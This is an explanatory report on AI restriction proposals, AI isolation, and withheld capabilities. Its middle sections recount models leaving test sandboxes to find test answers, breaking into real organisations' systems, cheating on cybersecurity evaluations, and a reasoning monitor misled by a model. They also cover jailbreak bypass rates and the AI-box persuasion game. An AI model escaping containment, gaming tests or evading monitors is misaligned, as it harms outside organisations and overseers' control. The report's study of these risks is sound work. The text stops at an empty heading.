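# What the end of AI isolation implies for other proposals to restrict AI

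## The proposals and the argument from AI isolation

Isolation, often called boxing, means running an AI system without access to the internet or other outside systems, so that it can act only through a narrow channel that people watch. Writers on AI risk debated the idea for years, but developers connected their models to the web, email and tools that run code. After incidents in 2026, some developers restored isolation, though only for training and testing.

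People have proposed several other restrictions on advanced AI. Some would confine a system to answering questions or leave every decision to a human. Others would cap how powerful a system may become or pause development. Whether the end of isolation means that a proposal has no chance depends a good deal on what it restricts and who has the power to lift the restriction.

### What isolation was for

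An AI much more capable than its makers might pursue goals they never intended, and they might find out only after it had acted. Isolation would contain such a mistake, because staff could read each answer before anyone acted on it and switch the machine off if an answer looked wrong. In the versions people discussed around 2010, only a few trained and suspicious gatekeepers would talk to the system.

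Isolating an AI to prevent harm also blocks its benefits. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI on computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete as "safe, but useless". Developers want AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, which requires it to affect the world. If the system may talk to just one person, and she builds whatever it describes without fully understanding it, the AI is acting on the world through her and the box no longer contains it.

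An AI could also get out of isolation because its makers chose to release it, a route that Sotala (2016) listed separately from escape in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. He argued that firms that let an AI run more of the business would outcompete firms that didn't. An established company might hold back for fear of an expensive malfunction, but a startup trying to displace it would have a strong incentive to take the risk. As evidence that large potential losses don't necessarily deter companies, he cited algorithmic trading, where a software glitch cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012 and companies still trust machines with enormous sums. Sotala also allowed for owners who release an AI because they believe it is safe, because they think confinement is wrong, or because they are desperate.

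### Four other proposals

An **oracle** is an AI system designed only to answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found even this narrow design hard to control. Isolation limits a system's connections, whereas an oracle design limits what the system does. An oracle design therefore rules out agents, which are systems that take sequences of actions towards a goal with little human direction at each step.

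The oracle limit is a design choice that the developer can reverse, and often the customer can remove it too. A short program that carries out each answer and feeds the result back as the next question will turn a capable question-answerer into something close to an agent, without changing the model. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of restricting AI, concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, so the original developer can't stop others from removing the limit.

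A **tool-only** mandate would limit AI to assisting a human who decides and acts. This permits more than an oracle design does, because a tool might draft a contract or prepare a payment as long as a person signs it. Aguirre instead locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. His "Tool AI" is any system that lacks at least one of these, including a bidding bot that acts alone but can do nothing else.

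Legislatures would have to impose a tool-only mandate. Aguirre would begin with liability, since regulation takes longer. Developers of systems in the overlap would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, while developers of weaker, narrower or more passive systems could claim a safe harbour. Only the legislature could repeal such a rule, but users could make it ineffective while it was still in force by approving whatever the system proposed. Aguirre pictures a chief executive whose role has shrunk to clicking "yes, go ahead", and Sotala expected people to stop checking a system's advice once it had a reputation for being right.

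A **capability cap** is a ceiling on how powerful an AI system may be. Regulators could set it by test results or by the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public when they wrote, would have exceeded that limit, since by their figures it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher, and add a limit on how fast a system may run.

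Governments would impose these caps and could raise them, so a cap could lose its effect without being repealed. In Aguirre's plan, each country or other jurisdiction that hosts AI systems sets the limit and adjusts it "as appropriate", with an international agreement to stop rivals from defecting. Scher and colleagues put a coalition in charge, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China, and they also let the thresholds change after the agreement takes effect.

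Bans on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, are also a kind of cap, defined by what the system can do. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills with this aim in the United States and the United Kingdom.

A **pause** is a halt to some or all frontier AI development, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. (Deliberately slowing development without halting it is pacing.) Proposals for a pause differ widely over who would act. The best-known request, a 2023 open letter, called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, as the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes. Astral Codex Ten's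 *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a debate about pausing, calls this kind of voluntary pause the "simple pause" and notes that the organisers found nobody to argue for it, though many participants had signed the letter.

At the other extreme, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system of rules and technical controls that would prevent training runs beyond a critical threshold. It would work like a capability cap, but it is a pause because the restriction is expected to be lifted eventually.

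Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder than it looks. A six-month pause ends on a set date. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from AI's dangers, so Congress would decide when the halt ends. Scher and colleagues quote a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It is not obvious who could declare that condition met.

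Actual bills mix these categories. Sanders' Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and, as MeriTalk reported in September 2026, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the act as the first call for an outright ban from a prominent American politician. People who violate or circumvent the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

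### The argument and where critics attack it

Written out in steps, the argument from isolation goes like this:

1. Isolation was cheap, and people discussed it widely.
2. Developers dropped it once connecting their models became useful.
3. The other restrictions cost more than isolation did, and they face the same incentives.
4. So developers will drop them too, or keep governments from imposing them.

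The word "cheap" in step 1 needs qualifying. Isolation is cheap to set up, since the developer only has to leave something unplugged, but maintaining it means giving up whatever a connected model would have earned. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that a fully boxed AI is useless. If that is right, strict isolation was close to the most expensive restriction a developer could keep, which casts doubt on the comparison in step 3. A company can sell subscriptions to an oracle, for example, but it can't earn much from a fully boxed AI. A long pause might well cost a developer more than isolation did, but step 3 requires this to be true of all four proposals.

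Another objection, to step 2, is that isolation was never a rule. No law required developers to keep their models offline, and none of them faced a penalty for connecting one. "Dropped" is therefore a strange word for passing over a suggestion. Their choice is good evidence of how developers behave when nothing constrains them, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave under a constraint.

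Defenders of the argument can ask why no law ever required isolation, which seems a fair reply. If the profits that led developers to connect their models also pay for lobbying against regulation, then the lack of such a law is part of what the argument would lead us to expect. Aguirre, who favours strict limits, complains that AI companies nearly always say they support reasonable regulation and then oppose any particular bill, such as California's SB 1047, which he considers mild.

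The claim in step 3 that the incentives are the same doesn't account for the difference between a default and a binding restriction. A default is a restriction that the developer or user can switch off without anyone's permission, as isolation was. A daily time limit on a phone app is another example, since the person who set it can switch it off in seconds without anyone else knowing. A binding restriction is backed by law, with a penalty for breaking it. The maker of a licensed medicine, for example, needs a regulator's approval before selling it, and anyone who sells it without approval risks prosecution. People do get hold of medicines illegally, but it takes money and nerve, and most never try.

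Law could also change the incentives by binding competitors. Much of the pressure to connect a model comes from the fear that a rival will do it first. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, made a similar remark about slowing down a month later, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. These statements are weak evidence, because the speakers risk nothing by making them while nobody expects the condition to be met, but they fit the view that competition drives much of the companies' behaviour. A national law, however, binds only those within its reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

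Someone can grant the first three steps and still resist the conclusion, because people who want to break a restriction may not be able to. Anyone can connect a model to the internet with ordinary software, but training a frontier model takes specialised chips that very few firms can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, describes how few suppliers there are. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Each of these is a chokepoint, an input or supplier that everyone needs and few control, so controls on it affect everyone.

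This last objection helps some proposals much more than others. Chip controls are directly relevant to capability caps and to pauses that work by limiting compute. They do much less for an oracle design or a tool-only mandate, which depend on what people do with a model after training. Chip controls may also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, which is uncertain, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about seven and a half years.

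### The questions for each case

The disagreement is now mostly about facts. Some of these facts can come from other restrictions on AI and on older technologies, such as laboratory biology and supersonic flight. The same six questions apply to each restriction.

- Is the restriction binding, or is it a default? A public promise falls somewhere in between, since breaking it can cost a company its reputation even where no court will act.
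- Is there a chokepoint? If there is, a few firms or governments can enforce the restriction on everyone else. If not, it depends on each party's restraint.
- Can outsiders verify compliance? This varies more than one might expect, even within AI. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. For a tool-only mandate the problem comes earlier, in deciding what to measure: *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that the field has no standard way to measure how autonomous an agent is.
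- What is the override cost? That is what it costs a party, in money, time, risk or reputation, to get round the restriction or lift it. For the phone setting the answer is a few seconds. Under Sanders' bill it could be 20 years in prison, multiplied by the chance of getting caught.
- Is there a substitute? This one cuts both ways. If a permitted product does nearly the same job as the forbidden one, few people will bother to cheat. But a substitute for a controlled input, such as a training method that needs fewer chips, makes cheating easier.
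- Who gains from breaking it, and do they also decide whether it stays? With isolation, the company that stood to earn money from a connected model was the company that chose whether to connect it. A regulator that licenses medicines does not earn money from selling them, although the firms that do can still lobby it.

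## AI isolation: dropped in deployment, restored in training

### From the box debate to connected products

People first argued about boxing in the 2000s and early 2010s, before there was any advanced AI to box. Optimists assumed that any sensible developer would lock up a dangerous system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that a clever enough system could talk its guard into letting it out. In 2002 he began testing this with a role-playing game, the AI-box experiment. He played the AI in a private text chat, and the other player, the gatekeeper, only had to keep refusing to release him. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, Yudkowsky recalls a gatekeeper who gave in despite standing to lose $20, while he himself had no money at stake. Yudkowsky won the first two games and lost two of three later ones with more money at stake. He kept the transcripts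 secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the gatekeepers who released him.

Five games against volunteers are weak evidence about superhuman AI, and they were only about whether a box would hold. There was much less discussion of whether a company would bother to build one.

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a research model that answered questions by searching the web and following links. It had live web access both in training and in use. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, could not access the internet. Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that could search the web in February 2023, and on 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT browse, run code and use other companies' services. About a week later a programmer published Auto-GPT, free software that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into a simple agent that could search the web. Anthropic did not add web search to its Claude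 chatbot until March 2025. By then companies were selling agents that could fill in forms and place orders on live websites.

In July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because the feature could show users text that publishers had put behind paywalls, and in September it switched browsing back on. The decisions had nothing to do with AI risk, but they show how easily a developer could connect or disconnect a product, since OpenAI needed nobody's permission for either one.

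Training changed less visibly. A language model first learns from a stored body of text, which requires no internet connection. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, and a model learning to browse needs something to browse. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs get no internet access while training, although the computers they train on are connected. WebGPT was already an exception in 2021. OpenAI's frontier models must have been another by 2026, because the company cut off live internet access during training that October.

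### Whether anyone asked for isolation

No major developer seems to have promised to keep its released models offline, and no law seems to have required it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents without undue delay, as The Next Web explained in *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), but a developer can meet both duties with a connected model. Two bills introduced in the U.S. Congress in the summer of 2026 concern stopping or slowing models rather than keeping them offline. One would let the government suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the other would require developers to be able to throttle or shut down their systems, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

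Safety advocates disagree about whether they ever asked for isolation. After the plugins came out, some people on AI-safety forums complained that their own side had spent years explaining why boxing fails and was then dismayed when companies didn't box anything. They said nobody had pressed OpenAI or DeepMind to keep their models offline, and that a real campaign might have delayed connected chatbots by a year or two. One participant had proposed training a model on data without information about humans or computers and studying it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The response was that the plan wasn't very useful because a vastly superhuman system would see through the arrangement.

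Others on the forums reject this history. They say most people agreed that a box couldn't hold an improving AI for long, but there was never a consensus against using one to buy months or years. Some had objected to WebGPT's live web access.

Both sides may be right, since objections in a forum thread don't amount to a campaign. It is harder to say what a campaign would have achieved. The open letter that asked for a six-month pause appeared the day before OpenAI announced plugins, and no leading lab paused. Keeping models offline would have been a smaller request than stopping work, but the letter's failure gives little reason to think companies would have given up a product feature because advocates asked.

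AI developers did isolate models for some tests. Security specialists have long run malware and other risky software in sandboxes so that it can't damage anything outside. AI developers adopted the practice for cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model tries to break into practice targets so the developer can learn how dangerous it would be as a hacker. Most of Anthropic's environments for these tests were meant to have no internet connection.

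### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack after leaving a sealed test environment. They had been looking for the answers to the test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, they got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The Center for AI Safety reported that the models had been loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

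The disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In the most serious, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had meant the tests to be offline and had told the models they were, but the environments were connected to the internet. In *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Insurance Journal reported a separate incident involving a Meta model.

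On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August among additional transcripts of connected tests. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as intended. It now concluded that the models had been reckless and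 had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. But it believed that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

That is plausible for Anthropic's cases, where nothing blocked the model's access to the internet, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI's, where the models got past a barrier.

Both companies stopped some work. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then cleared workloads one by one. It later paused RL on its newest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons, Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It wrote that the new security standards had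 brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

### Pressure to connect the tests, and the return offline

Even after the incidents, security specialists debated in August whether to give test environments controlled access to the internet. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argued that a benchmark has to come as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure. If a sealed test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular had built the environments in Anthropic's incidents, and The Next Web pointed out that the company was "not a disinterested party". But Anthropic itself had called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

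On the other side, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius". The British institute's experience supports him, since its testers had connected the model on purpose and it still did things they had not authorised. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that it was too late to keep models off the internet, because they were already being tested there, by design or by accident. But the fact that some tests were connected by accident is a poor reason to connect others deliberately, and developers could still disconnect their tests.

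Anthropic set out a compromise on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Cybersecurity evaluations would run offline by default, and testers would check the isolation before each one. If a test of an unreleased model needed the internet, Anthropic and the outside tester would determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went beyond its permitted targets.

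Within two months both companies had gone further. On 20 September one of OpenAI's in-house models got online during a training run, and the company paused its top training work until 1 October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. On 9 October Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, whether or not they involved hacking. The cut is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) on the day of the cut. The cases it describes include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around limits on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government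 agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

Anthropic's decision applies to evaluations. The company had separately set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, but it does not appear to have announced an offline rule for all frontier training. OpenAI announced such a rule on 23 October, and its models now practise browsing on web pages the company has stored. OpenAI said the rule would stay until better safeguards were in place. It also said full isolation was not yet possible, because tests still need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

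OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found flaws, and the company sent fixes to several of the open-source projects the barriers depend on. Constantin reports that OpenAI concluded the models had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but that it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. The restored isolation therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the barriers, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it will hold indefinitely.

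### Three meanings of "abandoned"

People who say developers abandoned isolation may mean that developers never adopted it, that they adopted it and later dropped it, or that a model breached it. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

It is more accurate to say that developers never adopted isolation for released products than that they dropped it. ChatGPT spent its first four months offline, but more likely because browsing wasn't ready than because OpenAI was restricting it. The company had been working on browsing since at least 2021.

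Clear cases of a developer adopting isolation and then dropping it are hard to find. RL training is a possible case, since OpenAI's frontier runs had live access by 2026 and much earlier training had not needed any. But it would count only if a company had an offline rule for training and then gave it up, and there is no public sign that any did. Testers would have dropped isolation if they had acted on the August proposals to connect their sandboxes, but OpenAI and Anthropic moved toward more isolation instead.

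OpenAI's July incident was a breach. Anthropic's four incidents fit none of the descriptions well, because the company had decided on isolation and wrongly believed it was in place. At least six months passed after the first incident before anyone searched for such incidents. If nobody checks that a restriction is in place, it can apparently lapse without anyone deciding to lift it.

The second step of the argument from isolation, that developers dropped the restriction once connection became useful, has less historical support than the usual telling suggests. Developers chose not to isolate their products, but they did isolate systems in testing. When that isolation failed, for technical and organisational reasons, they strengthened it. A breach is evidence against relying on isolation to contain a very capable system, as Yudkowsky argued all along, but it isn't evidence that developers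 had lost interest in maintaining it.

### Why isolation returned in training and not in products

Isolation was restored in training but not in deployment largely because training has a good substitute for the live web. A model can learn to search, compare pages and follow links on stored copies, and it makes little difference if the pages are a month old. But a customer who wants a train ticket needs today's timetable and a working payment page. Offline training is somewhat less realistic and was expensive to build, but an offline product would lose much of what people pay for. Customers can't see whether a model trained on live pages or stored ones, but they could leave an offline product for a rival that was still connected.

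Developers say they isolate models in training because the risk is higher there. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety training. In cybersecurity tests, developers also remove safeguards to find out what the model can do. The tasks reward persistence, and the AI Security Institute found cheating, meaning out-of-scope or prohibited actions, by every model it checked in its own cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs. Released models have filters that block many dangerous actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI likewise assigns sandboxes to research and relies on monitoring and safeguards once a model is in use.

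This explanation suits the companies, since it puts the restriction where it burdens them least, but it can be partly checked against what happened. When Anthropic ran its safeguards on the records of its three main incidents, the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A different filter, which screens autonomous actions in its products, would have blocked two. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes. So safeguards can substitute for isolation, but they would not catch everything. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, by OpenAI's estimate.

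Models are also easier to control during training, because the developer owns or rents the computers, employs the staff and can disconnect a run itself. After a product is released, millions of customers connect it to their own email, files and accounts, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. Outside the developer's premises, there is no single point where isolation can be enforced. Keeping released models offline everywhere would require a law, which would be very hard to enforce for downloaded models.

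Outsiders can verify very little, even on the developer's premises. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but Anthropic's July report covered three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic itself needed two searches to find its own incidents. It has since given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. This is better than relying on a company's word, but it required Anthropic's consent. By late August, no European authority had said publicly that a company had notified it of any of the incidents.

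Isolation in training is still a default, although it is now backed by a public promise. No law requires OpenAI to isolate its training runs, so it could reconnect them at any time, and unless someone disclosed it, the public might not find out until something went wrong. The deterrents are some embarrassment and the risk of another incident.

That risk is probably why the companies changed their behaviour. In 2023 a developer that connected its model got the revenue, while any harm was speculative and would mostly fall on other people. In 2026 the incidents interrupted the developers' own research for days or weeks at a time, so isolation in training became partly a way to keep that research going. The same companies still decide whether to keep isolation. OpenAI has made better safeguards its condition for ending the rule, and it will judge for itself when it has them.

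## Capabilities that AI developers withheld, and for how long

Isolation limits what a model can reach. AI developers have also limited what the public can use, by withholding finished models or some of their abilities because people could do harm with them. The law did not require most of these restrictions, so they also show how long a company keeps a restriction it can lift at any time. They are easier to date than isolation because the companies usually announced them.

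In the table, a restraint starts when the developer announces it and ends when the general public can use the capability, even if filters still block some uses.

| What the developer withheld | Reason given | Start | End | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Fake news and spam | February 2019 | November 2019 | Planned last step of a staged release; no strong evidence of misuse |
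| LaMDA, a chatbot (Google) | Biased, hateful or false answers | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | A rival's release (ChatGPT) |
| Editing of real faces in DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | Deepfakes | April 2022 | September 2022 | New safeguards |
| Realistic images of public figures (OpenAI) | Deepfakes | April 2022 | March 2025 | Policy change |
| Identifying people in photographs (OpenAI) | Privacy | March 2023 | Still withheld in 2025 | – |
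| Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample (OpenAI) | Impersonation | March 2024 | No general release a year later | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview's general abilities (Anthropic) | Hacking | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, in Fable 5 | New safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability (Anthropic) | Hacking | 7 April 2026 | Still restricted | – |
| Astra's strongest hacking abilities (OpenAI) | Hacking | September 2026 | No date given at the announcement | – |
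| Cryptographic weaknesses (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Attacks on encrypted data | Undisclosed; announced December 2026 | Still restricted | – |

The restraints that ended lasted between two months and almost three years. The oldest applied to GPT-2, a language model that wrote realistic paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called the decision to withhold the code and training data an unusual step. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to the full 1.5 billion, and outside researchers studied the risks between releases.

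OpenAI's research on GPT-2 didn't clearly favor release. In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, and that results like these made it more cautious. In November it reported that readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. This result made it more inclined to release the model, because the next-largest version, already public, had scored 6.72. A staged release makes that reasoning easy, since each step looks small compared with the last. Researchers also found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had by then released larger models.

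LaMDA is the clearest case of competition leading a developer to release a capability it had withheld. Google demonstrated the chatbot in May 2021 but gave the public access only through a limited test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA. OpenAI cited better filters when it allowed users of DALL·E 2, its image generator, to edit real faces. In 2025, it ended its general refusal to depict public figures and let those who objected opt out.

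### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans for a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same test (Simon Willison, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

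Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for giving defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet.

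One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and described its safeguards as robust enough, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement. Part of the explanation may be that on 2 June the company was looking for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and the ones it released were deliberately imprecise. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but separate AI systems called classifiers screen what people ask Fable 5. If a request seems to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that harmless requests would sometimes trigger it.

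In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Participants in a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours tried to evade the classifiers but found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats all the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief session.

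After 63 days, the public got a model with Mythos-level skill at programming, research and office work, but not access to the hacking ability that had been the reason for the restriction. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, only to Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how quickly Anthropic had moved from a handful of organisations to a public version, which is fair for the model but not for its most dangerous skill.

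Anthropic has kept this division, apart from an interruption that began in June, when a US export-control order took both models offline, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened a three-tier access programme through which security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.1. The restriction has therefore loosened considerably since April, but it has not ended.

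### Other restraints that still hold

OpenAI has adopted a similar split. On 1 September it announced that Astra would soon be generally available but that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also keeping some discoveries secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The newer "post-quantum"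 standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic publishes some findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The deciding factor seems to be whether publication would endanger something people currently rely on.

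Secrecy about the cryptographic findings may well last longer than most of the other restraints, because the companies give up some scientific credit but no product. The need for secrecy will also fade as the rest of the world moves to the new standards. The danger is rediscovery, because if two companies found weaknesses independently within months, a third could too.

### How long until someone else offers the same thing

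Two durations matter here, and they can be very different. The first is how long a developer withholds a capability, and the second is how long it takes before anyone offers that capability without the restriction. The harm the developer fears becomes possible at the end of the second.

| Capability | Time until the developer's general release | Time until someone else offered a rough equivalent |
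|---|---|---|
| Full-size GPT-2 | 9 months | 6 months |
| LaMDA | 22 months | 18 months |
| Editing of real faces | 5 months | Between 4 and 5 months |
| Images of public figures | Almost 3 years | Between 4 and 5 months |
| Voice copying | More than a year | Already on sale |
| Mythos-level hacking | More than 8 months | Between 4 and 7 months |

In all six rows, someone else released a similar capability before the developer lifted its restraint. Two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019. From August 2022, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, an image generator that would alter real faces and depict celebrities. The startup ElevenLabs had been selling voice copying for about a year when OpenAI announced that Voice Engine was too risky for general release. This doesn't mean that rivals made the developers lift their restraints, since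 OpenAI kept refusing to depict public figures for two and a half years after Stable Diffusion came out and kept to its original schedule for GPT-2.

The range for Mythos-level hacking reflects a disagreement about which model first matched it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but their finding is also awkward for Anthropic. In June, it had expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to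 12 months, and one with open weights appeared in under three months.

The research group Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 a little lower. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That interval reaches back to about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview if counted from October, but to January or February, before the announcement, if counted from GLM-5.3's release. The later date in the range comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI tested the models on simulated networks and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the first open-weight model to perform at Mythos 5's level. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

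### The open-weight lag

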